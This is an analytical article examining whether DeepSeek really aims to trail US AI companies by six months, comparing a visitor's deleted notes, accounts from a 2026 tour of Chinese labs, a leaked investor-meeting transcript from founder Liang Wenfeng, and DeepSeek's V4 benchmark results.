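# The report that DeepSeek aims to stay six months behind US AI companies

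## DeepSeek and what the June 2026 notes said

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company in Hangzhou that builds large language models and publishes most of them for anyone to download. According to a June 2026 headline on Digg, a news aggregation site, DeepSeek "aims to remain" about six months behind US AI companies. The claim comes from a single post, "Notes on DeepSeek", which the writer Niko McCarty published on 10 June 2026 after visiting the company. McCarty made the milder claim that DeepSeek was "content for now to remain ~6 months behind".

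The difference matters to anyone who wants the leading US companies to slow down. A company that means to trail them by six months would presumably slow down too, while one that is merely late would keep going and catch up.

### The company

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He had studied AI at Zhejiang University and struggled through several business ventures before succeeding in quantitative trading with the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek came out of that fund about six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and it relied on High-Flyer's profits and the computers the fund had bought for trading. It closed its first round of outside investment only in June 2026, the month of McCarty's post. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan, more than any other outside investor.

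In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, a model designed to be cheap to run, and charged so little for it that other Chinese companies cut their prices too. Liang later said that DeepSeek's costs had fallen and that everyone should be able to afford AI, and that winning users had not been the main purpose. 李 (2026), in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, a feature for the technology site Leiphone, recounts this and says DeepSeek seldom advertises and prefers to talk about model architecture and training efficiency.

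DeepSeek became famous abroad with R1, which it released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a "reasoning" model, meaning that it works through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek made it from V3, a conventional language model it had released the month before. Willison (2026), a weblog on language models, quotes the researcher Nicholas Carlini's summary of the method: give V3 hard problems, then train it to do more of what it did when its answer was right and less of what it did when its answer was wrong. OpenAI had announced its own reasoning model, o1, only the previous September. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* raised a common question at the time, how a small newcomer could catch up within months if the best AI really required multi-billion-dollar budgets and years of research.

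DeepSeek's next big release took more than a year. On 24 April 2026 the company released preview versions of V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, and called V4 the most powerful open-source platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026). When McCarty's notes appeared seven weeks later, V4-Pro was therefore DeepSeek's flagship, though still a preview.

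In September, DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of a new family, and announced that it would phase out V4-Pro because V4.1-Flash performed better, cost less and ran faster. It released an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) quoted DeepSeek as advertising "stronger benchmark performance, faster task completion, and shorter outputs". The update was still the newest model on the company's release list on 23 November.

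A larger V4.1-Pro is due. 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported on 8 November that DeepSeek had begun testing it on some users. The main evidence was one developer's private test, in which the model answering under the name V4-Pro passed 32 of 50 tasks, compared with 24 for the August version. This is weak evidence, because the developer may have been testing the smaller V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek had said that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to that model until the new Pro model launched.

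### Frontier, lag, compute and open weights

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Companies test new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders usually have to use the public frontier, which counts only released models. Willison called V4 "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price", and The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* placed the October update "closer to frontier models". Both comparisons were with the public frontier. The distance to the best unreleased model is larger, but outsiders can only guess by how much.

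Lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. If R1 matched o1, DeepSeek's lag on reasoning models in January 2025 was about four months. But the lag depends a good deal on which capability one picks. Second Thoughts described V3, which came out only weeks before R1, as a largely successful attempt to catch up with GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so by that measure the lag was up to 21 months.

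McCarty's "~6 months" could refer to DeepSeek's lag when it releases a model or to its distance from the frontier on the day of the visit, and the notes do not specify which. The two can differ because a follower's distance from the frontier grows between its releases and drops at each new one. Suppose that V4-Pro, when it was released in April 2026, equalled the best US models of late October 2025. Its lag at release would be six months, but DeepSeek's customers would still have been using it on 10 June, when the matching US models were seven and a half months old.

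Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. More compute generally makes a model more capable. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, so a Chinese company may trail because it is short of chips rather than by choice.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. These are the numbers that training adjusts. Once people have downloaded a model, DeepSeek can't take their copies back. V4-Flash-0731, a version from the end of July 2026, has 304 billion parameters and is a 167-gigabyte download. When DeepSeek released an update of V3 in March 2025, Willison noted that a developer had a compressed copy running within hours on a $9,499 Apple desktop computer.

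V4.1-Flash is also open-weight, under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. It has 552 billion parameters, but only 8 billion are active while it reads and 16 billion while it writes. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text, and their number is a rough measure of what it costs to run. Franzen (2026), reporting on the launch for the technology site VentureBeat, gave off-peak prices of $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of new input and $0.60 per million of output, with peak rates twice as high. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put the earlier July version of V4-Flash at roughly 3 cents per benchmark task, while the models that scored higher, among them the US models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cost between 40 cents and $3.

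DeepSeek has recently set conditions for releasing its model weights. A policy dated December 2026 sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can freely release a model that is below the strongest existing open-weight model. One that equals or exceeds it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek may not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model stays safely below the company's red lines. The company says it remains committed to open weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

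### What McCarty wrote

The original post has disappeared, and some readers have doubted it, but copies survive. *'DeepSeek' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists "Notes on DeepSeek" under "Anonymous 2026".

McCarty went to DeepSeek's building in Hangzhou and met the heads of data and infrastructure. According to the notes, the company has 300 employees and they "don't care to scale further just yet". The notes also mention pride in R1 and describe DeepSeek as "content for now to remain ~6 months behind" the US companies.

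Both statements of attitude are limited in time, one by "just yet" and the other by "for now." They also read like McCarty's paraphrase of a conversation, so it is hard to tell whether "content" was a manager's word or a visitor's impression. "Scale" is also ambiguous. In AI it usually means bigger models and more compute, but next to a staff number it most naturally means hiring.

The pride in R1 is consistent with the rest. R1 made DeepSeek famous around the world, even though it came out about four months after OpenAI had shown that a model of this kind was possible. People who had been through that could reasonably conclude that coming second does a company little harm.

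### What the headline changed

Digg's headline replaced "content" with "aims". Being content with a situation means tolerating it without much distress, even if one never chose it. An aim is something a company works towards and would defend if circumstances threatened it. A company that aims to stay behind OpenAI would have to refuse a free way to catch up, whereas one that is merely content to be behind would accept. Nothing in McCarty's sentence suggests that DeepSeek would refuse.

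Digg's summary made a smaller change of the same kind, turning "don't care to scale further just yet" into "no plans" to increase headcount. It was probably right to read "scale" as headcount, but omitting "just yet" lost the hint that the company might soon change its mind. The company did so in early September, three months after the post, when the head of the team behind DeepSeek's agent software advertised about 150 engineering positions, as 刘 reported.

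Digg acknowledged on the same page that no source confirmed an explicit target, but readers who saw only the headline would have missed this.

### Four ways to read the sentence

The plainest reading of "~6 months behind" is that it describes the present gap. On this reading, two managers thought their models trailed the American ones by about half a year, and the remark about being content was just a relaxed way of saying so. Benchmarks can test that estimate. It could be wrong even if nobody misled McCarty, since people inside a company can misjudge their own position.

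McCarty's word "content" is most naturally read as a claim about effort too, that DeepSeek knows about the gap and is not straining to close it. If that reading is right, the company will pass up ways of going faster that it could afford, for instance by hiring slowly or not using investors' money. According to 李, Liang repeatedly stressed "restraint" at a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, though the leaked record of that meeting remains unauthenticated. This restraint concerned which businesses to enter. DeepSeek would not try to capture every part of the value that AI creates, and it would leave out 3D and video generation to concentrate on step-by-step reasoning, agents and continual learning. Liang regards these as the main route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Restraint of this kind is compatible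 with trying to reach AGI quickly.

According to the headline, DeepSeek is deliberately trailing US companies. That would make commercial sense, because the leader pays for the experiments that fail, and a follower can see which direction worked and take it at lower cost. Showing that DeepSeek follows this strategy would require evidence that it could go faster but chooses not to, such as idle chips, finished models that it holds back, or a plain statement from Liang. The heads of data and infrastructure would know about the chips, but the notes contain nothing from them about spare capacity.

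Six months may also have been a target to catch up to. A company eight or ten months behind might well describe six months as a gap it hopes to reach and could accept, and a visitor writing up notes afterwards could shorten that to "content to remain". The word "remain" counts against this reading because it implies that DeepSeek was already about six months behind. If the reading were correct, the headline would have DeepSeek's direction backwards, because the company would be speeding up to get within six months of the leaders.

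## What visits to Chinese AI labs can show

Niko McCarty trained as a biologist and is not an AI specialist. Astera's profile *Niko McCarty* describes him as a molecular bioengineer, former data journalist and writer. He was a founding editor of the biotechnology magazine Asimov Press, and its masthead lists his degrees in synthetic biology and science journalism.

McCarty visited DeepSeek on a Tuesday in early June 2026, with at least one other person, since he writes "we" throughout. He met the two managers and walked briefly through the labs, where everybody seemed young and there was a lot of discussion. The building has twelve storeys and no DeepSeek sign. When he asked why there was no sign, his hosts said that many companies used the building and that "we are not special".

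McCarty deleted the post within hours, but readers had already pasted it into discussion threads. There is no record of him explaining why he deleted it. People sometimes delete posts because a host objects or because strangers are arguing in the comments, so the deletion is weak evidence about whether the notes were accurate.

McCarty ended by asking the team what the highlight had been so far and what their plans were for an exit, meaning a sale or stock-market listing. They named R1 as the highlight. He added that they had not pointed to any future model or vision and seemed proudest of what they had already done. The saved text of his notes then ends with the sentence about being content to remain six months behind. McCarty records no question about the gap or about strategy. The hosts may well have mentioned six months, since the figure must have come from somewhere, but "content" looks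 like a conclusion he drew from how they talked about R1.

### The doubts readers raised

Some readers objected on the same day that DeepSeek's hiring suggested it did want to grow. Job advertisements are better evidence of this than a visit, and the research group Epoch AI has reviewed more than 1,600 of them from six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.

Others said that much of the research staff works in Beijing, while McCarty had gone to Hangzhou. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) gives this doubt some support. White described meeting DeepSeek staff in both cities several weeks earlier, counted the company among Beijing's institutions, and called Hangzhou its second office. McCarty called the Hangzhou building the headquarters and named DeepSeek as one of the exceptions to the rule that the big labs are in Beijing. Both could be right if the company has its headquarters in Hangzhou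 and many of its researchers in Beijing. In that case, McCarty walked past only part of the staff, and perhaps not the people who train the models.

At least three other foreign writers met DeepSeek staff that spring, so McCarty's visit was not so improbable, despite the objection that the company rarely talks to outsiders and would be unlikely to host a biology writer. DeepSeek is guarded, though. In July it suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors in the first, according to Fortune (2026).

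In one reply, McCarty wrote, "Fortunately I'm not a journalist". He had been one, so he presumably meant that he was passing on what he had heard without a reporter's checks. That doesn't answer any of the three objections, but it is useful to know when reading the notes. One harsher reader called the notes a puff piece by someone who had not noticed, or had not minded, that his hosts were managing him.

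### What two managers could know, and what they might hold back

The heads of data and infrastructure know about the chips and probably also have a decent idea of how DeepSeek's models compare with American ones, so their estimate of the gap deserves some weight.

White describes DeepSeek as very top-down, with Liang as "the ultimate decider", so whether the company aims to keep that gap is up to him. DeepSeek has only 300 employees, so its head of infrastructure presumably talks to Liang often and would notice if he had stopped caring about the frontier. But this is still one person's impression of Liang's intentions.

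The managers also had reasons to sound less ambitious than they were. In April a committee of the US House of Representatives had advanced a bill to restrict foreign companies from training their models on the outputs of American frontier models. Another Chinese AI company, Z.ai, had been on the US government's trade blacklist since January 2025. A DeepSeek manager who told a visitor from California that the company would soon overtake OpenAI might reasonably have expected further US restrictions. DeepSeek also did not need to impress McCarty to raise money. On 16 June, days after his post, Trivium China (2026) relayed a report that the company had closed its first outside funding round at more than $7.4 billion, so the terms were probably nearly settled when he visited.

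Chinese researchers also have a domestic reason for modesty. Wang (2026) argues in *Mandate of AI* that in China the large questions about AI's effects on society are left to the state, so researchers keep to safe answers. Afra Wang, who grew up in China, toured the main labs that spring with a group of Western writers. She heard the same modest sentence about AGI from one researcher after another and called it "the wisdom of what not to say".

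The modesty may also have been sincere. Wang found that almost nobody in the Chinese labs thinks their labs are near-equals of Silicon Valley. People who expect to be behind for reasons they can't change may talk about it calmly.

### The April and May tour

Wang's tour is the best available check on McCarty's account. SAIL, a media group, organised the nine-day trip in late April and early May 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 on the day most of the party landed. The group included White, chief technology officer of the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used AI software, and Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI and wrote Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Kevin Xu covered the trip in his newsletter Interconnected, and a British analyst of Chinese AI covered it in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*.

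These people sat through many of the same meetings. When they agree, it counts for less than agreement between strangers would.

| Account | DeepSeek | Other AI companies named as visited or met |
|---|---|---|
| White | Met staff in Beijing and Hangzhou | Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai, AIInnovation, Ant Group, Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance |
| Interconnected (Xu) | Met staff | Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai, Ant Group, Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance, RWKV |
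| China Chatbot | Visited | Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai, Alibaba, Xiaomi |
| Interconnects (Lambert) | Not named | Moonshot, Z.ai, 01.ai, Ant Group, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Meituan |

It is unclear whether Lambert visited DeepSeek. He told Shao in the interview *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that the group got every lab on the days it wanted "except for DeepSeek". That could mean that DeepSeek refused a visit, or only that it offered another day. The transcript is machine-made and garbles some names, so its exact wording is weak evidence. Later in the interview, Lambert said that he had no idea what DeepSeek was doing.

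Xu met DeepSeek but did not attribute remarks to particular labs, because so many of the conversations were private. The China Chatbot writer quotes people at Moonshot but no one at DeepSeek. Of the four, only White reports much about DeepSeek from its own people. He had a long dinner in Beijing with someone who had been at the company since its hedge-fund days, and coffee in Hangzhou with a few friends on the team. He has known the company since 2025, admires it, and campaigns for open-source AI, all of which probably led people to speak more frankly with him and made his account kinder.

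The official meetings were less frank. Lambert told Shao that two to four communications or operations people usually sat in, and more at Alibaba. Some researchers had their managers in the room. Xu's group did not ask whether labs used smuggled chips, since it had "no interest in being naughty guests". The China Chatbot writer warned that the people the visitors met were "doing their best to make a favorable impression", and there were usually only a few of them at each company. A Chinese newspaper covering the tour quoted one host as saying that such exchanges were a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

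Lambert wrote in an essay that Chinese labs felt like an ecosystem rather than battling tribes, with nothing but respect for their peers. A reader who worked at one of the labs commented that the tribalism was real, and that Lambert had perhaps missed it because people did not want to show it to a visitor. Lambert is an expert who talked to many labs over several days, whereas McCarty had one meeting at DeepSeek, outside his own field.

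### What the travellers heard

Lambert suggested that Chinese models might always resemble the US frontier of three to nine months earlier. In the interview he put the benchmark gap at six to nine months, and added that the closed American models seemed better in everyday use in ways that are hard to measure. Wang cited an Epoch AI estimate of about seven months for China as a whole and thought the true gap might be growing. White, Xu and the China Chatbot writer gave no figure. The six months McCarty reported falls within both of Lambert's ranges and is close to Epoch's estimate. But these are outsiders' estimates, and McCarty noted that the DeepSeek team reads Western writers on AI, so its managers may have been repeating a number they had read.

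Lambert also called the Chinese labs "fast-followers", which is the closest anything from the tour comes to the attitude McCarty described. A lab that waits for others to show that a new kind of model works will always trail by at least the time it takes to copy it, even if everyone there wants to be first. A researcher in Beijing told Shao about one practical cause. US labs buy specialist training data under exclusive contracts, and Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to lapse, then pay a tenth or a twentieth of the price. They choose to wait because they lack the money to buy the data earlier.

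Nobody on the tour described a lab that had enough chips. Interconnects reports "desperation" for more Nvidia hardware, the standard for training, and says that the labs would obviously buy it if they could. Wang called the appetite insatiable. One founder told her that his company was required to buy chips from Huawei, the main domestic supplier, but did not use them. When Xu's group told one set of hosts roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher, the hosts were astonished. White was more optimistic about Chinese chips and thought DeepSeek had moved to Huawei further than its rivals had. Lambert did not believe that DeepSeek had trained its model on Huawei chips at all. That two experts on the same trip disagreed about this suggests that visiting a lab does not reveal how much it relies on Huawei chips.

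Later evidence fits both the labs' desire for more chips and their calm about the shortage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after an AI conference in China, found that labs still wanted more high-end chips but had reorganised their work around the shortage, which had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". A manager at such a lab could sound content even if the company had not given up anything available to it.

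Researchers at several labs told Xu that AGI is when the AI can replace them, and they sounded curious about this and hardly worried. Technicians at Moonshot told the China Chatbot writer that AI safety research was "overrated", and that with so little compute they had no need to study the dangers of superintelligence. The writer's conclusion that AGI was not really these companies' concern is too strong. Lambert found Z.ai very interested in AGI, and Wang pointed out that the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building towards it. Researchers who seem indifferent to AGI may be shy or busy, or may not set their company's goals.

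The accounts differ on jobs. McCarty's hosts kept bringing up job losses as their main concern, and a Moonshot researcher told the China Chatbot writer that he worried more about the labour market than about existential risk. White, however, heard nobody in eight days describe AI agents as a way to replace colleagues, and he found little of the American anxiety about unemployment. His observation does not refute McCarty's, since people can build a tool to help their colleagues and still fear what it will do to the job market. But it makes it risky to assume that two managers' worries are typical of people in Chinese AI.

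### How McCarty's claims compare

Of McCarty's claims, the staff number has the best support. White had written in May that DeepSeek had around 300 people, most of them in their mid-twenties, and he too called it much smaller than other labs. Both men presumably got the figure from employees, so it is what DeepSeek tells its guests, not an independent count. The tour accounts also support McCarty's claims that DeepSeek's rivals regard it highly and that Chinese researchers talk little about a hostile AI takeover.

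McCarty is the only source for several other claims. One is that the building is unmarked, which anyone in Hangzhou could check. Another is that the managers denied that DeepSeek does red teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on a model before release to find dangerous behaviour. McCarty alone also reports the statements that the company did not care to grow just yet and that it was content to stay behind. None of the other travellers reports hearing anything similar from DeepSeek or any other lab.

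What visitors heard about chips makes it less likely that the labs are content to stay behind, at least if that means turning down the means to go faster. So does the account of the one long-term insider, Zhang Chi, who worked as a researcher at ByteDance from 2025 to 2026 and has since left for a university. In an interview with Che for *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang described shortcuts that Chinese labs take to catch up with the US and said he thought the gap was widening anyway. ByteDance is a different and much richer company, so this is only indirect evidence about DeepSeek.

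Visitors' impressions of how hard people work are poor evidence of a company's aim. White visited one lab on a holiday weekend, saw perhaps six engineers at their desks, and concluded that the long hours of Chinese AI workers are a myth. Xu, on the same trip, wrote of researchers who worked overtime through a national holiday and probably slept on cots in the office hallway. Even an accurate record of hours at DeepSeek would not be enough to determine its aim, because a lab trying its hardest with too few chips and a lab happy to be second could keep the same hours. Telling them apart would require knowing what Liang would do with more chips, and none of these visitors reports having met him.

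## What DeepSeek's founder and papers say about the gap

Liang Wenfeng spoke to DeepSeek's new investors for nearly four hours on 20 May 2026, three weeks before McCarty published his notes. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July. If it is accurate, Liang thought DeepSeek was further behind than McCarty's hosts did, and he described a six-month lag as a goal the company had not yet reached.

### The meeting and the leak

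DeepSeek held the meeting online when it had more or less settled who would invest. Each institution could send two people. Most of the investors had never met Liang, who spoke first and then took questions. This account comes from *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026), published on 18 June, after people in the market had begun sharing Liang's remarks. Beliūnas (2026), who writes a newsletter on finance and AI, gives the date of the meeting and says the recording lasts 3 hours and 44 minutes.

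Liang had more money at stake than anyone he was addressing. He put 20 billion yuan into the round himself, twice as much as Tencent did, according to Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China.

A PDF of the transcript began to spread on the Chinese internet around 22 July. DeepSeek suspended its second funding round partly because of the leak, just as investors were expecting to sign. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported for Bloomberg that the company had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan and might resume the deal later.

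### Is the transcript genuine?

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text when Zhang reported on it for Yicai on 23 July in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Fan and Li had not verified it either, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer their questions. The evidence that the text is authentic is therefore circumstantial, though fairly good.

Liu's article is the best evidence, because it came out five weeks before the leak. Liu quoted Liang as saying that if AGI made up 20% of GDP, a company that wanted 5% would lose to one that wanted 1%, which would lose to one that wanted 0.1%. The transcript contains the same argument with the same percentages. In both accounts, Liang calls his staff ordinary people and names team stability as the biggest risk. In both, an investor asks such long questions that Liang loses track of one and has to hear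 it again.

Some small details in the transcript differ from Liu's account. A forger could have taken the matching details from Liu, but would probably have copied these too. Liu says the meeting was held on Tencent's conference software and that Liang forgot the third question, while in the transcript the host mentions a Zoom chat window and Liang forgets the second. Such mismatches are common when one of two accounts is second-hand. The text also looks like uncorrected speech recognition, with unfinished sentences and garbled names. At one point the video drops, apparently because of an incoming phone call.

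The transcript is probably genuine in substance, but individual words and figures are less certain. Fan and Li separately reported that Liang had promised investors he would pursue AGI and keep developing open models, which gives some support to what he says about his aims in the transcript. The transcript is the only source for his figures for the lag.

### What Liang said about time

The figures came up in a discussion of China's shortage of computing hardware. In the Chinese text, Liang says in a single sentence that the gap with the US might be 12 months, or 12 to 18, or 6 to 12. He then simplifies this to two years behind with a twentieth of the computing power, and a moment later to one to two years. He wanted DeepSeek to have computing power closer to the American level and to shorten the lag to "six months, three months". He called this a 目标, which means a goal or target.

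Zhang summarized the passage as a current lag of 12 to 18 months and a goal of three to six months. The summary is fair, but it leaves out the lowest and highest estimates and turns what sounds like two successive steps into a range. English readers could easily miss the passage because The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, published only selected answers and cut this one off before the figures.

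Liang gave both 6 to 12 months and two years for the same gap within a few sentences, so neither figure is a measurement. "One to two years" may be a stock phrase. In July 2024 Liang had told the journalist Lily Yu that people often put the gap between Chinese and American AI at one or two years. It is also unclear whom he meant by "we". Zhang took it to be DeepSeek, but the investor had asked about China, and Liang switched between the two throughout the meeting.

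Liang himself called the formula a narrative, and it was a good one for investors. Being a year or two behind looks like an achievement if DeepSeek uses a twentieth of the compute, and it suggests the company could do more with more money for chips. The formula makes DeepSeek look slightly better than it should, because any given level of capability takes less compute to reach once somebody else has reached it.

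Just before giving the figures, Liang made the remark that comes closest to McCarty's "content". He said DeepSeek had to put up with models that were smaller and somewhat behind, but that being behind gave it more time to find clever methods. He had just described the compute shortage as something the company had to work around, so he was making the best of a constraint. Still, a colleague who repeated the remark to a visitor could easily have sounded content.

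In other answers Liang was less patient. When he listed what would ultimately separate AI companies, he ranked time second, after cost, and said that a few months earlier or later made a difference. He expected Chinese AI to be roughly level with foreign AI in one or two years, and thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones before the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a lag of up to two years, unless he meant only that Chinese models would be good enough for most uses. He did not expect to overtake the US in every area while the US had so much more compute, but he thought DeepSeek might get ahead in a few areas it chose.

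When asked about scaling, DeepSeek's founder said that the company wanted to scale and that only a lack of compute was stopping it. McCarty's hosts said they "don't care to scale further just yet", which would contradict their founder if they meant bigger models. This makes it more likely that they were talking about staff.

One exchange may name the American models that DeepSeek is trying to match. An investor asked how the company should divide its researchers between an unsolved problem and the more definite task of bringing its coding agent up to the level of what the transcript calls "Office" and "MIS". Liang replied that "Office" was a fairly certain target and "MIS" only a goal. The Low Down's editors took "MIS" to be Miles, which they describe as DeepSeek's own training software. But a company wouldn't talk about catching up with its own software, and the words are more likely machine-garbled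 versions of Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's Claude models. If so, Liang was telling investors that he expected to catch up with Opus and hoped to catch up with Mythos.

### DeepSeek's published estimate

A month before the meeting, DeepSeek had published a smaller figure for the gap in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the V4 models. On standard reasoning benchmarks, V4-Pro at its highest reasoning effort beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's researchers took this to suggest that V4's development "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months".

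The range seems to be based on release dates. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the models that V4 matched were released about six months earlier. A model that outperforms models of that age but falls slightly short of the newest ones is presumably less than six months behind.

But the estimate covers only reasoning. DeepSeek's own results were much less even across other kinds of task:

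| Test | What it measures | V4-Pro | Best US model in DeepSeek's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 3206 | 3168 (GPT-5.4) |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Contest mathematics | 95.2% | 97.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Apex | Very hard mathematics | 38.3% | 60.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 57.9% | 75.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 67.9% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) |
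| GDPval-AA | Professional work (rating) | 1554 | 1674 (GPT-5.4) |

V4-Pro was ahead in programming contests and far behind on facts and the hardest mathematics. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that all the open models still lagged behind the closed ones in coding work done by agents. These results are hard to reduce to a single number for the whole gap.

Outsiders thought three to six months understated the gap. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reported the figure but added that the gap "feels further". CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, found V4 roughly level with US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected but behind on CAISI's own.

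The report ends with DeepSeek's plans, which include a simpler architecture, more stable training, faster responses, longer tasks for agents and support for images. The plans contain no date for catching up and no suggestion of holding back.

### Six months as a resting place and as a goal

The statements about the gap differ in what they compare as well as in their numbers:

| Date | Source | Size of the gap | What is compared | Attitude |
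|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Liang's interview with Yu | One or two years, as people often put it | Chinese and American AI | Originality matters more |
| 24 April 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | About 3 to 6 months | Reasoning benchmarks, released models | None stated |
| 20 May 2026 | Investor transcript | From 6 to 12 months up to two years | "We" and the US | Six months, then three, is a goal |
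| 10 June 2026 | McCarty's notes | About 6 months | Not specified | Content for now |

The different comparisons can explain most of the disagreement over numbers. According to the V4 report, DeepSeek was already three to six months behind in April, so Liang probably wasn't thinking of reasoning benchmarks when he called six months a goal in May. He was more likely thinking of everything the best American models could do, including at least one that was not public. In a partly garbled answer, he told investors that DeepSeek should end up close to its rivals among models of the size it could afford, but was considerably behind a larger, unreleased model.

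McCarty's hosts probably had the published range in mind, since its upper end is six months. Their company had released it nearly seven weeks before his post, and Willison had quoted it in his write-up of V4.

The difference in attitude is harder to explain. The visitor's hosts at DeepSeek may have understated their ambitions, and they had political reasons to do so. Modesty can't explain the six-month figure, though, because modest hosts would have exaggerated the gap, and six months is shorter than most of their founder's estimates.

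Liang had the opposite incentive, because investors like to hear that a gap will shrink. But DeepSeek had nearly settled the round by the time they met, and he was its largest investor. He also spent much of the meeting explaining that he would not put revenue first, and he volunteered that overtaking the US across the board was unrealistic. A founder trying to impress investors would probably not have said that, so his stated goal warrants only modest skepticism.

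Both accounts could also be accurate if the managers were calmer than Liang. White called Liang the ultimate decider, but Liang told investors that he can only push through what his staff already agree on, and that his own steering has a limited effect. Founders like to describe themselves this way. If this is true of DeepSeek, the mood of two senior managers matters more than White's description suggests.

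The transcript also supports the idea that six months was a target to catch up to. Liang had named that figure as a goal three weeks earlier, and his heads of data and infrastructure may well have known about it. If one of McCarty's hosts said that six months would do for now and three would come later, that would explain McCarty's "for now", but not his "remain". More likely, his hosts mentioned the April estimate without sounding troubled by it, and McCarty added the idea that they were content with the gap.

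### Imitation and originality

Liang already objected to following in May 2023, when DeepSeek was new. He told 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that DeepSeek was going to build AGI and would investigate the mysteries of GPT-4 while replicating it. Replication alone would be cheap, because a company could work from published papers and code and train a model in a few attempts. Liang chose research even though it required many experiments and comparisons, and therefore more compute and better people.

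The same journalist, named Lily Yu in the English translation, interviewed Liang again in July 2024. Liang told Yu that Chinese AI could not follow forever, and that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He said Chinese companies had treated progress in computing as something that fell from the sky, and that they had been lying at home for 18 months until better hardware and software emerged. He said DeepSeek meant to reach the technical frontier.

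He also estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute for the same result. He attributed a factor of about two to weaker model design and training, and another factor of two to poorer use of data. DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps.

Choosing to stay behind US companies would be strange for someone with Liang's views. However, the interviews are two and three years old, and they partly served to attract recruits. Liang told Yu that the hardest problems attract top talent, so he had a reason to sound ambitious.

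They also suggest why he might not mind a lag of some months. A company that values originality can be proud of a model released half a year late if it contains new ideas. McCarty's hosts named R1 as their highlight, although OpenAI had released a similar model first. V4 is a similar case, since its technical report is largely about a new way of handling very long texts. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for storing what it has already read.

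### Restraint

Li's article described Liang's "restraint" as a decision about which businesses to enter, and Liang gives his reasons in the transcript. He expects AI to become such a large part of the economy that no company could keep all the profit. In his view, a company that tries will meet resistance and lose to a rival willing to take less, but a company that takes too little will not survive.

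He applies this restraint to prices. DeepSeek charges other companies for access to its models at a rate that recovers the cost of the equipment in about ten months, although he believed that doubling the price would nearly double revenue. When he cut the price of one model to a quarter, he said, employees cheered in the company chat. He took the same view of the users who rushed to DeepSeek in early 2025. The company tried to serve them well but did not fight to keep them, because he saw their business as a sesame seed and AGI, still to come, as a watermelon. He also described open weights as a form of restraint.

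DeepSeek gives up only money, users and side products here. Liang gives them up because he believes this makes the company more likely to reach AGI, so his restraint can't be a reason for going slowly towards AGI. His restraint doesn't extend to hardware either, since he told the investors he would buy every chip he could get at a reasonable price.

Liang seems to tolerate delay. The one interest he would not compromise on was keeping the team together. As long as people stayed, he said, other setbacks could delay DeepSeek by perhaps a year but could not make it fail. He also said employees seldom work overtime, and that assigned tasks should take up no more than half their time. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concluded that he "doesn't sound like he is racing against time".

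That is a fair impression of his tone. But Liang says people can go home on time because the company attempts so few things, and he defends this slack as necessary for good research. If he is wrong, DeepSeek will be slower than it could be, but not intentionally.

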